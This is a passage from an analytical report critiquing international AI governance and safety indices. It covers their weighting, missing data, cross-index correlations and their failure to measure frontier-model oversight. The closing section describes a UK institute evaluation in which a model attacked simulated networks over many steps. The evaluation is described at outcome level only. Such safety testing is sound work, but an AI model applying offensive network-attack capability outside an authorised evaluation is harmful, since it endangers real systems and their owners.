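An institute's work can affect the total indirectly, through the instruments pillar. The technical framework listed there for the United Kingdom is Inspect, software that its institute publishes for testing AI models, and Japan's is a guide to safety evaluation from its own institute. Both are useful, and Inspect especially shows technical skill, but they earn credit as published tools or documents. An institute that kept its findings confidential and persuaded a developer to fix a dangerous model would earn no credit for that work.

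#### Safety laws

According to the *Global Index for AI Safety*, 17 of the 40 countries it covers have a safety law or technical framework, and nine have both. The summary names New Zealand as one of the nine, but the appendix lists no law for New Zealand and lists both a law and a framework for Singapore.

The makers acknowledge that most of the laws cover cybersecurity and information security, and that laws aimed specifically at AI safety are scarce. China's entry is its Cybersecurity Law, and the American entry is a 2015 Senate bill on sharing information about cyber threats. Some entries, including South Korea's and Canada's, are bills. These laws might help an agency learn about an attack, but they weren't written to let anyone inspect a frontier model.

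The EU's AI Act doesn't appear. In the column for laws, France has no entry, and Germany's entry is a law on information technology security. A few months later, the same team gave EU members full marks for the Act in AGILE. The team had only asked a different question, but a reader comparing the two indices could easily conclude that European law had changed between February and July 2025.

#### Papers, participation and company grades

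Much of the rest of the index is about people outside government. The research pillar counts publications and patents. The makers use keywords and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, to identify safety papers. China accounts for 28.8% of the papers from the 40 countries and the United States for 28.1%. These figures show where specialists work, and so where a government might recruit them, but a university can publish many AI safety papers without the government hiring any specialists.

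The participation pillar covers companies and academics as well as governments. Its ten initiatives include declarations from AI summits, the first meeting of the safety institutes' network, an open letter on the risk of extinction from AI, voluntary commitments by developers, and three academic dialogues. The United States took part in all ten. Signing a declaration requires little of a government, and a company's voluntary commitment gives the state no new power over that company.

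In the index's pillar on existential safety, the government's strategy counts for 60% of the score. The makers found no government with such a strategy, so every country gets zero for that part. The other 40% comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave AI companies in 2024 for their plans to control very advanced AI. Only the United States, the United Kingdom and China had graded companies. The highest grade was Anthropic's D+. The United Kingdom's D is that of Google DeepMind, which an American company owns. A country's score could therefore rise because a company improved its plans, even if its government had no part in the change. The institute published newer grades in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which lists Yi Zeng, the chief scientist of AGILE, among its experts.

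### Twelve questions on democratic values

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American nonprofit, rates countries on whether their AI policies respect democratic values. Its researchers answer twelve questions about each country with yes, partly or no, then sort the countries into tiers. The first edition covered 30 countries, according to the Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), and the fifth, from May 2025, covers 80. *The bible of AI and democracy is here* (Spanz, 2025) describes a 1,500-page review with more than 7,000 footnotes and contributions from over 1,000 participants in the Center's policy clinics.

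The footnotes are a strength because readers can check the evidence for each answer. The score is coarse, though. If "partly" counts as half a point, twelve questions allow only 25 totals for 80 countries, so ties are unavoidable. "Partly" can also cover very different situations, such as a regulator that lacks staff or a bill that has reached its second reading.

International commitments feature prominently. Zeng and colleagues' survey of similar indices notes that the updated index includes a question on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and Spanz lists endorsement of that treaty first among the developments highlighted in the 2025 edition. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* opened its findings with the influence of the OECD and G20 principles. A treaty can lead to national laws that give a regulator real powers, but a government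 earns credit for endorsing it before that happens.

The state's own conduct is also a central concern. *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (Yoder and Randolph, 2025) opens its presentation of the 2025 edition with questions about how the Trump administration was using AI to look for waste and fraud in federal agencies. These questions matter for a democracy, but they too concern the state as a user of AI.

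### Governance without a regulator

Some indices use "governance" or "regulation" to describe things that have little to do with regulators. The *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, scores 40 economies on 37 indicators across four equally weighted dimensions: capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. The United States ranks first with 77.5 and China second with 71.4, compared with an average of 39.3.

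The index includes the supply of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and digital infrastructure aid to the Global South. Both can spread the benefits of AI. But an order to the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so releasing a model could raise a country's governance score while making oversight harder.

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index rates how ready the economies of 174 countries are to adopt AI. Richer countries generally score higher. One of its four parts, "Regulation and Ethics", is based on general measures of government quality and on how well a country's law adapts to digital business, though its name could easily be mistaken for a rating of AI regulators. A country with an efficient civil service and flexible commercial law could score well on this part without having any officials who work on AI. If that country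 then set up a well-funded body to test frontier models, its score would change only if the new body improved those general ratings.

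## How weights, missing data and the choice of index change a country's rank

The United Arab Emirates ranks 19th in the corrected 2025 Oxford Insights index, and Kenya ranks 68th. If the index counted only Governance and Resilience, the two pillars closest to oversight, the Emirates would fall to 72nd and Kenya would rise to 36th.

### How strong pillars make up for weak ones

The table by Iida and colleagues gives the Emirates and Kenya similar scores for Governance, 72.50 and 70.63. Their Resilience scores differ greatly, at 43.15 for the Emirates and 70.74 for Kenya. The unweighted average of the two pillars is 57.8 for the Emirates and 70.7 for Kenya.

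With all six pillars and the weights inferred earlier, the Emirates score about 69.9 and Kenya about 52.6. Kenya leads by 27.6 points on Resilience, but this adds only 2.8 points to its total because the pillar has a weight of 10%. AI Infrastructure alone gives the Emirates an advantage of 8.7 points in the total. Under these weights, one point of AI Infrastructure compensates for 2.5 points of Resilience. If the Emirates' Resilience score fell to zero, about 17 extra points on AI Infrastructure would restore their total.

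According to the OECD's handbook, the weights in an average determine how much a high score in one subject can offset a low score in another, though people usually read them as measures of each subject's importance. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how much computing power can make up for a lack of preparation against new risks.

The usual remedy is the geometric mean, which multiplies the pillar scores $P_{pc}$ instead of adding them:

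$$CI_c = \prod_{p=1}^{6} P_{pc}^{\,w_p}, \qquad \sum_{p=1}^{6} w_p = 1$$

Using the geometric mean makes little difference for these two countries. The Emirates' total falls from 69.9 to 68.2, which moves them down three places, and Kenya's falls from 52.6 to 50.2. The gap between them grows slightly because the geometric mean penalises Kenya's weak infrastructure as well as the Emirates' weak resilience.

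It penalizes scores near zero much more heavily. Bolivia, which ranks 139th and scored zero for Policy Capacity, would get a total of zero and tie with 17 other countries for last place.

According to the OECD's handbook, arithmetic and geometric means are both unsuitable when a high score on one goal cannot reasonably make up for a low score on another. The handbook describes a method that compares countries in pairs and counts only which one leads on each item, not by how much. But the Emirates lead Kenya on five of the six pillars, which carry 90% of the weight, so they would rank higher under this method too, and Kenya would come out ahead only if the ranking left out most of the index.

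The table below uses the published pillar scores to show how far other countries would move.

| Country | Rank in the corrected index | Rank with six equal weights | Rank on Governance and Resilience alone, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| China | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Denmark | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 | 25 | 72 |
| Kenya | 68 | 65 | 36 |

With equal weights, Denmark would enter the top five and China would drop out of the top ten. The last column shows that the United States ranks first because of the other four pillars, although the column is not a ranking of frontier oversight.

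A pillar's influence also depends on how widely its scores spread. AI Infrastructure has two-thirds more weight than Governance, but its scores range less widely, from 16.63 to 91.77, compared with 1.39 to 94.57 for Governance. Infrastructure can therefore separate two countries by at most 18.8 points in the total, about a third more than the 14.0 points for Governance. If every country had the same score on a pillar, its weight would not affect the ranking.

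### The correction of January 2026

Oxford Insights released the 2025 edition on 22 December and replaced it in January 2026. In a footnote to the new rankings, the company says that the December publication "included incorrect scores and rankings" and that the new one has "updated, validated data", but it doesn't say there what went wrong or which countries it affected.

The two versions offer an unusual test of reliability, because the makers, the framework and the year are the same. Since the inferred weights fit both versions, the differences must come from the data or how the company processed them. Cruz, a reporter for the Philippine newspaper *BusinessWorld*, listed the December ranks of 17 Asian countries, including these eight:

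| Country | December 2025 | January 2026 | Places gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| China | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Japan | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Taiwan | 26 | 31 | −5 |
| Indonesia | 42 | 46 | −4 |
| Philippines | 49 | 43 | +6 |
| Vietnam | 57 | 45 | +12 |
| Mongolia | 100 | 94 | +6 |

Thirteen of the 17 countries changed rank, and the average change across all 17 was 3.2 places. Yet their order stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the versions. The index is reliable for ranking South Korea against Mongolia, but less reliable for ranking it against China.

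News coverage gave South Korean readers the wrong order. Asia Business Daily's *Policy Leadership but Infrastructure Falls Short... Korea's AI Readiness Overtaken by China* (2025), for example, reported growing concern that the country was falling behind. The corrected table puts South Korea three places ahead of China. China's total rose in the correction, from 75.55 to about 76.27, but it lost two places because other countries gained more. Only 0.6 points separate fifth place from eighth, so a small error in one pillar can reorder South Korea, Germany, Singapore and China.

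The Philippines' total rose by about 2.75 points. Its scores for Policy Capacity and Public Sector Adoption stayed the same, while Governance rose 12.5 points, from 70.84 to 83.34, and accounted for 1.9 points of the increase in the total. The Governance increase is exactly one-eighth of the scale, so a single item may have gone from no credit to full credit. The correction moved the country up another six places, nearly as many as the seven Cruz had reported it gaining since the previous edition.

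The error barely changed some countries' ranks. *+14 spots in a year* (2025), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, announced the day after the release that Ukraine had placed 40th, and its corrected rank is 41st.

The 17 countries are all Asian, so the average change elsewhere could be different. The comparison also covers only the errors that Oxford Insights found and fixed. It does not test whether the indicators were the right ones, because an index could give the same ranks every time and still measure the wrong thing.

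### How far different indices agree

Switching to a different index can change a country's rank much more than a correction does. In *Are we ready for AI?*, Levy Yeyati (2025) compared the published scores of five indices in November 2025. Levy Yeyati, an economist at Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires, argues that governments invest in whatever the indices reward. The five indices were the Oxford Insights index, Stanford's Vibrancy Tool, the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, Tortoise Media's Global AI Index (which favours commercial activity) and the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit (which covers the wider digital economy).

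For each pair of indices, he took the countries that both cover and calculated the Pearson correlation between their scores:

$$r_{xy} = \frac{\sum_c (x_c - \bar{x})(y_c - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_c (x_c - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c (y_c - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_c$ and $y_c$ are country $c$'s scores on the two indices, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average scores. The correlation is 1 if the scores rise together along a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises. The ten pairs had an average correlation of 0.47. At that correlation, one index accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other's scores.

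Levy Yeyati then added the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI, and the average correlation fell to 0.33. That implies an average of only about 0.20 for the eleven new pairs. His appendix attributes the fall to AGILE alone, but AGILE's correlations are 0.50 with the Oxford Insights index and 0.72 with the International Monetary Fund's. For AGILE alone to explain the fall, its correlations with the other three original indices would have to average about −0.3. His main text attributes the fall to both new indices, which is more plausible.

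The averages hide a wide range:

| Pair of indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and International Monetary Fund | 0.93 |
| Tortoise Media and Stanford's Vibrancy Tool | 0.88 |
| International Monetary Fund and Stanford's Vibrancy Tool | 0.32 |
| Tortoise Media and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford's Vibrancy Tool | −0.44 |

#### Why a high correlation proves little

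The correlation of 0.93 between the Oxford Insights and International Monetary Fund indices is weak evidence that they confirm each other's findings, because they share some United Nations data and both favour countries with money and competent administrations. In Levy Yeyati's regressions, a country with twice the income per person scores about 4.9 points higher on the Oxford Insights index and 4.7 points higher on the Fund's. Income and a marker for Latin America and the Caribbean together account for 39% of the variation in the first and 43% in the second. Other measures linked to income, such as an index of paved roads, would probably also have a fairly high correlation with both.

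Two indices can therefore agree closely even when neither measures frontier oversight. If a government set up a strong body to test models, both of its scores might stay the same, and the correlation between the indices would still be 0.93.

The figure may also be out of date. Levy Yeyati labels his Oxford Insights data as 2023 but gives China's rank as 23rd, which Iida and colleagues report as its 2024 rank. Both editions used the old three-pillar index, so their scores can't show how closely the 2025 edition agrees with the Fund's index.

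His dataset also seems to have errors. The notes to one chart list 364 countries with Oxford Insights scores, about twice as many as the index covered, so some countries must appear more than once. If the regressions also contain repeated rows, their results look more certain than they are.

#### Why a low correlation may be harmless

The Global Index on Responsible AI concerns human rights, while the Vibrancy Tool gives higher scores for research, investment and other activity in AI. Estonia ranks sixth in the Global Index and 32nd in the Vibrancy Tool. China ranks 32nd in the Global Index and second in the Vibrancy Tool. Both rankings can be right, because a country can have a huge AI industry and poor protection of rights, or the reverse.

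The Vibrancy Tool also covers only 36 countries, most of them fairly rich. Differences in income create much of the agreement between the global indices, so a sample with less variation in income will usually have lower correlations. A few unusual countries can also shift the result in a sample this small. The United States scores 75 on the Vibrancy Tool, more than twice the score of second-placed China, and Pearson's measure is sensitive to such outliers. Pearson's $r$ stays the same when someone converts a 0–1 scale to 0–100, so different score scales can't contribute to the low correlations, although Levy Yeyati suggests they might.

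Different aims don't explain everything. Six of the seven indices have a component for innovation or research, and the average correlation between those components is still only 0.58. The components on governance are even less consistent. These are their correlations with "Governance and Ethics", the old Oxford Insights dimension that mixed data protection and cybersecurity with AI ethics:

| Component of another index | Correlation with "Governance and Ethics" |
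|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund: regulation and ethics | 0.85 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI: government frameworks | 0.76 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI: government actions | 0.71 |
| Tortoise Media: government strategy | 0.40 |
| AGILE: governance effectiveness | 0.16 |
| AGILE: governance instruments | 0.15 |
| AGILE: governance environment | 0.02 |

The AGILE figures are less certain than the others because they come from at most 40 countries. They are also consistent with what the AGILE pillars contain, such as counts of AI incidents and surveys of public trust. Someone who wants to call a country strong or weak on "AI governance" could probably find an index to support either claim.

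#### India's 61 places

Levy Yeyati also subtracts each country's best rank from its worst. The spread is 4 places for the United States, 12 for the United Kingdom, 30 for Estonia, 31 for China and 61 for India. The figure for India is striking, but it compares positions in lists of very different lengths:

| Index | India's rank | Countries in Levy Yeyati's list | Position, as a share of the list |
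|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Vibrancy Tool | 4 | 36 | 11% |
| Tortoise Media | 10 | 83 | 12% |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 25 | 138 | 18% |
| Oxford Insights | 45 | 183 | 25% |
| International Monetary Fund | 65 | 191 | 34% |
| OECD Going Digital | 25 | 44 | 57% |
| AGILE | 34 | 40 | 85% |

India ranks fourth in the Vibrancy Tool and 65th in the Fund's index, a difference of 61 places. The indices do disagree about India, but comparing ranks alone makes the Fund's index look the harshest. AGILE is harsher, since it places India 34th of 40, near the bottom of its list, while 65th of 191 is in the top 35%. Shares of a list aren't fully comparable either, because it is harder to rank high among 36 leading AI countries than among 191 countries of all kinds.

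### Missing data and closed governments

Iida and colleagues think China's gap with the United States is almost certainly narrower than their ranking suggests, because China's government discloses so little. If fuller disclosure raised China's Public Sector Adoption score of 49.02 by about ten points, the country would move from eighth place to third. With South Korea's score on that pillar, China would be 0.01 points behind second-placed France.

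The researchers know the direction of the error, but the table gives China a single rank with no range. Most readers will see that rank without having read the warning 48 pages earlier.

China is an extreme case of a common problem. When researchers find no evidence of a policy, it may not exist, or they may have missed it. If they enter a zero in both cases, the score depends partly on how easy a government's policies are to find. Levy Yeyati thinks this hurts Latin American countries such as Uruguay and Brazil, which document many of their initiatives in Spanish or Portuguese. Letting governments submit evidence, as Oxford Insights does, should correct some omissions, but it helps most where officials want a better rank and have time to pursue it.

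Estimating missing values can also hide what is unusual about a country. According to UCLA's page on the dataset, Oxford Insights filled gaps in the 2024 edition with the average of a country's peer group, and left out seven countries that had too little data. All seven have ranks in the 2025 edition. A peer average is a sensible guess for something like internet speed, which tends to be similar in similar countries, but a poor one for an unusual institution. If only one country in a group had a body that could test frontier models and its data were missing, its estimated score would not reflect that body.

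In *AGILE Index 2025*, Zeng and colleagues estimate missing values from past trends and correlations between indicators. A country with good networks and many researchers would therefore tend to get good estimates on other indicators too, even though the index is supposed to test whether these strengths occur together.

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* reports no Digital Government Index data for Germany or the United States, a more cautious approach than estimating their scores.

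The OECD's handbook quotes two statisticians, Dempster and Rubin, who called filling gaps in data "both seductive and dangerous" because the finished dataset looks complete. It advises index makers to publish a measure of how reliable each estimate is. One way to do this is multiple imputation, which means filling each gap several times with different plausible values and calculating the index each time. Missing data hardly matter for a country that ranks between 20th and 24th in every version, but a single published rank is misleading for one that ranks anywhere between 15th and 45th.

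### Testing the finished ranking

The OECD's handbook recommends the same approach for every other choice, which it calls uncertainty analysis. The makers rebuild the index many times, dropping an indicator, allowing for errors in the data, changing the scaling, trying other plausible weights, or replacing the arithmetic mean with a geometric one. This gives each country a range of ranks instead of one.

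Sensitivity analysis goes further and works out which choice causes most of the variation. A standard measure is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $Y$ is the result, such as a country's rank, and $X_i$ is one uncertain choice, such as the weights. $E[Y \mid X_i]$ is the average result when that choice is fixed and all the others vary. If $S_i$ is 0.6 for the weights, fixing the weights would remove 60% of the variance in $Y$ on average. The index's makers would then know to justify their weights more carefully than, say, their scaling method.

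The OECD's technical paper on its AI index includes robustness and sensitivity tests. Oxford Insights publishes each country's rank without a range, although anyone can download the full dataset and run some of the tests. Stanford's Vibrancy Tool leaves testing to its users, who can move sliders to see how other weights change the order. Weighting is only one of the choices on the handbook's list, and trying a few settings doesn't show how the ranking would change across hundreds of them.

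The OECD's handbook points out that robustness alone doesn't make an index sensible, and it calls a sound theoretical framework the primary ingredient. If all the indicators in an index rose and fell with national income, almost any set of weights would give nearly the same ranking. The index would pass the robustness tests easily, but it would do little more than rank countries by income.

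## Which parts of oversight the indicators cover

A ranking can reflect only what its indicators record, however stable it is. The table below shows which of the six functions of oversight each of five publications covers. A direct measure would record the function itself, for example by counting the unreleased models a government tested last year. A proxy records something the function usually depends on, such as a law or an institution. "No list" means the mark is based on the index's published pillars, components or findings, because its full list of indicators wasn't available.

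| Function | Oxford Insights index | OECD.AI Index | Stanford's policy series | Global Index on Responsible AI | AGILE Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Proxy: an AI law (no list) | Nothing known (no list) | Proxy: AI laws passed; witnesses at hearings | Proxy: legally binding frameworks (no list) | Proxy: AI laws |
| Gaining access to models | Nothing known (no list) | Nothing known (no list) | Nothing: the count of models released describes developers | Nothing known (no list) | Nothing: the count of open models describes developers |
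| Testing them | Proxy: membership of the safety institutes' network (no list) | Possible proxy: mechanisms for assessing AI systems (no list) | Proxy: state-backed AI supercomputers | Nothing known (no list) | Proxy: a certification mechanism; attendance at the network's first meeting |
| Detecting incidents | Proxy: a commitment to monitor AI risks (no list) | Nothing known (no list) | Nothing: no series on incidents | Proxy: a monitoring system, as evidence of implementation (no list) | Nothing: the incident count doesn't show who noticed them |
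| Acting on findings | Proxy: an AI law (no list) | Possible proxy: the governance component (no list) | Proxy: AI laws and federal regulations | Proxy: evidence of implementation (no list) | Proxy: AI laws; a governance body |
| Staying independent of developers | Nothing known (no list) | Nothing known (no list) | Nothing: no series on regulators' funding | Nothing known (no list) | Nothing: the item on governance bodies asks only whether one exists |

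At most 15 of the 30 cells contain a proxy, and none contains a known direct measure. Some of the proxies are marked on weak evidence. The OECD's two possible proxies are based on what it recommends governments do, and the 28 indicators may include neither. But unlisted indicators could fill some of the cells marked "nothing known".

No column in the indices is a known proxy for access or independence. Both concern the relationship between a government and a developer, while the indices mostly record facts about one country at a time.

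### Function by function

A law is the usual way to get documents that a developer would rather keep private, so four of the five columns have a proxy for obtaining information. But the proxy may not respond to the laws that matter most. In AGILE, Zeng and colleagues give points for three kinds of law: a comprehensive AI law, a law on a particular field of AI, and a data protection law that covers AI. A US federal law requiring frontier developers to report their safety tests would probably be of the second kind, because a comprehensive law has to address AI in general and AGILE treats generative AI as a particular field. Laws on self-driving cars are also of this kind, and Zeng and colleagues date the first of them to 2017–18, in the United States, Italy and Norway. The item is scored yes or no, so if a self-driving car law has already earned the United States its 100 points, the new law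 would add nothing.

Counts of AI models are the indicators most closely related to access. In AGILE's data, China accounts for 50.3% of the influential openly released models and the United States for 24.8%. Any government can download and examine such a model without asking the developer, but only after release, when everyone else can too. The points also go to the country where the model's authors are, rather than to the governments that can examine it.

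The proxies for testing have little in common. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents its count of state-backed supercomputers as a proxy for a country's high-end computing, because the data cover machines for training advanced models. Evaluators may get no time on those machines, and they may not need it. Public bodies can rent private clusters through cloud services, as Stanford HAI points out, so a government with no supercomputer could still have a capable testing team. AGILE's certification item seems an equally loose proxy for testing, since a national scheme for certifying medical imaging software would appear to satisfy it.

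Incident counts vary widely by source. Zeng and colleagues report that the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor recorded about 4,000 more incidents in 2024 than in 2023, a 104% increase, which implies nearly 8,000 in 2024. The AI Incident Database, which Stanford's report uses, has 233 for the same year. The *Global Index for AI Safety*, from the same team as AGILE, also has a dimension for safety incidents, which it groups with cybersecurity. Unlike these counts, Oxford Insights' proxy, a promise to monitor risks, at least concerns the government. A direct measure would need the date an incident happened and the date the responsible agency learned of it.

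Every column has at least a possible proxy for acting on findings, but laws differ in force far more than the marks do. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closest to measuring action on findings directly because it includes evidence of implementation, though that evidence can be as little as a consultation.

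Of the oversight functions the indices leave out, independence is the hardest to justify omitting, because a few simple facts would help assess it, such as who pays for the testing body and whether it can publish without the developer's consent. The OECD already collects similar information in its policy database, where officials state whether an initiative received private funding. If a safety institute reported such funding, its independence would deserve a closer look.

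### Two safety institutes with the same mark

No index in the table has a known indicator for a safety institute's access to models. Suppose one institute has forty staff, writes good guidance, attends the international network's meetings, and tests only models that any customer can use. A second institute gets new models several weeks before release, with the filters removed, and has twice persuaded a developer to postpone a launch. The two differ mostly in access, but both of their countries belong to the network, so both would get the same credit on a membership item in the Oxford Insights index. AGILE would give both countries full marks for having a governance body and for attending the network's first meeting. The *Global Index for AI Safety* would list both institutes as national institutions.

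The membership item still carries some information. As a made-up example, suppose that four of the nine countries in the network test models before release and that no other country does. A country picked at random from the 195 in the Oxford Insights index would have a 2% chance of being one that tests, compared with 44% for a country picked from the network. But every member gets the same mark, so the item can't distinguish the four that test from the five that don't. An index is probably more useful for comparing members such as Kenya, Canada and Japan than for showing that Tuvalu doesn't test frontier models.

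Published sources don't even agree on which countries have an institute. The table sets Iida and colleagues and Stanford HAI beside ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications:

| Country | Iida and colleagues | ITU | Stanford's chapter on responsible AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Member of the network, with an institute | Has an institute or an equivalent | Member, without an institute |
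| Kenya | Member | Has an institute or an equivalent | Member, without an institute |
| New Zealand | Member, with an institute | Not named | Not listed |

Timing and definitions explain some of this. Stanford's list dates from 2025, so it may predate an Australian institute. ITU counts "equivalents" and doesn't claim its list is complete. But New Zealand isn't on the UK AI Security Institute's list of the network's ten members, so Iida and colleagues appear to be mistaken about it. If the scores contain the same mistake, New Zealand could have gained a little under one point out of 100, judging by the weight of an average Resilience indicator.

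The item may also cover more than membership in the network. Iida and colleagues write that the four highest-ranked countries in East Asia, including China, are members or have their own institute for monitoring AI risk. China isn't a member. If the researchers scored the item the same way, a domestic institute outside the network would score the same as membership, and China's score would depend on what they counted as an institute.

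### The government scored and the government that oversees

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider, access and evaluate a model, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. On paper, these powers cover four of the six functions. The Act gives these powers to the Commission alone, while national authorities supervise many other kinds of AI system. A country index has no row for the Commission, so its makers have to either credit member states with powers they don't hold or leave those powers out.

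The indices score the United States as a nation, but California and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier AI.

| Index | EU law and the Commission | US state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights | Its makers attribute part of Western Europe's strength to EU law | Its makers discuss SB 53, but its effect on the national score is unknown (no list) |
| OECD.AI Index | Not known (no list) | Not known (no list) |
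| Stanford's policy series | No entry for the EU; member states' own laws count | A separate series for each state |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Not known (no list) | Not known (no list) |
| AGILE | Counts as a national law in states that apply it | Excluded |

AGILE has the clearest scoring rules. A country gets no points for a regional law that is still in draft and all 100 once it applies the law. Zeng and colleagues count 14 EU members and non-member Norway as enforcing the AI Act. So 15 of the 40 countries get full marks for the same law, although only one body enforces its rules on general-purpose models. A reader could easily take these scores to mean that 15 regulators oversee frontier developers.

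Whether to credit member states for the AI Act depends on what the reader wants to know. The Act should count in Ireland's favour if the question is whether any authority supervises the models on sale there, but the Commission's powers should be left out if the question is what the Irish government can do about those models. Readers can't answer either question from the published scores. Under the same EU law, Ireland has the highest Governance score in the Oxford Insights index, while Zeng and colleagues class it among the "Governance Shortfallers", countries whose AI development has outpaced their governance.

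AGILE's rule excludes anything a state or province enacts. This avoids crediting the US federal government for a state's law, but the United States would also get no credit for California's SB 53, even though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. AGILE does count law made above the national level, regardless of whether it gives a government more power over a developer than state or provincial law does.

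Iida and colleagues put SB 53 first among North America's developments of 2025 and describe it as the United States' first regulation of frontier AI. If it raised the American score, the country gained points for a law that the federal government might not have wanted. Stanford HAI lists an executive order of December 2025 that sought to limit or override state AI laws. Five months earlier, the Senate had removed a proposed ten-year ban on such laws from a spending bill. A single national score can't show that the federal and state governments disagree about whether to regulate.

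Stanford HAI's separate series for state laws is the best way to attribute laws to the government that passed them, at least within the United States. A state's frontier AI law adds one to that state's total and doesn't change the national total. Stanford HAI doesn't do the same for Europe. Italy's AI law of September 2025, which complements the AI Act, qualifies for the national count, but the AI Act itself doesn't appear anywhere in the series.

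An index could deal with both problems by giving the EU its own row and recording which level of government holds each power. This would take little work, since only a few jurisdictions have any power specific to frontier models. However, the index would no longer be a simple ranking of countries.

### The reply that the indices have another purpose

The indices' producers never set out to measure frontier oversight, so most of the blank cells shouldn't count as failures of the indices.

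Producers sometimes claim more for their indices than the indicators support. Iida and colleagues state that their measures capture whether AI's benefits arrive while "national security is being protected", but a strategy's promise to monitor risks isn't enough to support that claim. The OECD advertises its index as giving "a holistic view of national AI ecosystems", although its technical paper warns against using the index as a measure of overall AI readiness. Readers who see only the advertised description are not entirely to blame for expecting too much of the index.

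This defence is weakest for AGILE, because the index rests on the principle that a country's governance should match its level of AI development. Zeng and colleagues count 375 large-scale AI systems in their 40 countries, and attribute about 60% of them to the United States and China. By that principle, these two countries need the most demanding governance. But the index measures development in quantities, such as the number of large-scale systems and its ratio to GDP, and governance largely through yes-or-no items. If a country went from ten such systems to a hundred, it would still get full marks for having a governance body, even if its committee had not changed.

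Index producers could also point out that most countries use models built abroad and have more reason to care about adoption, rights and procurement. In Stanford HAI's data, the United States and China accounted for about two-thirds of model releases by the end of 2025 (2,467 of 3,685). A health ministry in Ghana will get more from a well-written contract than from a legal power to delay a launch in San Francisco, which it would struggle to enforce.

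But this argument applies to some of the six functions more than others. Incidents happen wherever people use a model, so a government that imports all its AI still needs to learn quickly when a model has leaked patient records or helped someone break into a power company, and it needs a way to get answers from the developer. Leaving incident detection out of a global index is therefore harder to justify than leaving out the power to halt a release. The argument also doesn't apply to the few countries that host frontier developers. The United States, France and the United Kingdom rank first to third in the Oxford Insights index, so readers could most easily mistake a high rank for evidence of frontier oversight in the countries where that oversight matters most.

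The shortage of comparable data is a better excuse. Published sources disagree on whether Australia even has a safety institute, so nobody can expect an annual table of what each institute tested and on what terms. Developers and governments may also keep those terms confidential. Stanford HAI reports a lack of comprehensive data even on an easier subject, governments' preferences when they buy AI, because the subject is new and procurement records are opaque.

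The task is still possible despite the shortage. Oxford Insights has to fill 13,455 cells, one for each of 69 indicators in 195 countries. Asking one question about each of the six functions to the nine countries in the safety institutes' network, China and the EU would fill 66. Some governments would refuse to answer, and Germany and the United States didn't take part in the OECD's 2025 survey on digital government. But if the table recorded each refusal, readers could still see which governments had shown their powers.

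This works only if the index's makers show which data are missing. Under AGILE's rules, when there is no figure from an earlier year, researchers fill a missing indicator with the score of its dimension, and a missing dimension with the score of its pillar. Suppose they added frontier testing as an eighth dimension of governance instruments. A country that averaged 85 on the other seven and disclosed nothing about testing would get 85 for testing too, so withholding the information would not lower its pillar score.

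*Middle East AI News*'s "Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness", which uses the December scores, reports that Egypt got 100 for Policy Capacity, level with the United Kingdom, and led the Arab world on Resilience with 62.81. Both statements match the index. A reader who concluded that the two governments are equally able to examine a frontier model would be misreading the scores, because Oxford Insights never made that comparison.

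## Scores compared with what governments have shown they can do

A published test of a frontier model is good evidence that a government had access to the model and people who could examine it. One way to check the Oxford Insights scores is to list the governments that have published such tests and see whether the corrected 2025 scores distinguish them from similar governments. The pillars to check are Governance, which covers principles and rules for AI, and Resilience, which includes preparing for new security risks.

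The British and American governments clearly belong on the list. Other governments may have published tests, and a government that tests in secret would be missing, so a government's absence from the list doesn't prove that it can't run tests. Two cases are too few for any statistical conclusion. They could reveal an obvious mismatch between scores and records, but a good match might be luck.

### What the British institute has tested

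The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun testing models before their release by February 2024. Later that year, it and its American counterpart published two such tests, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), so it already had a long record when Oxford Insights released the index. Developers cooperate by choice, and AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as voluntary.

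AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI told the model to attack simulated networks and gave it the access to do so. Taking over one of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take it over, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks that it had already entered. AISI doesn't state whether it ran these tests before the announcement.

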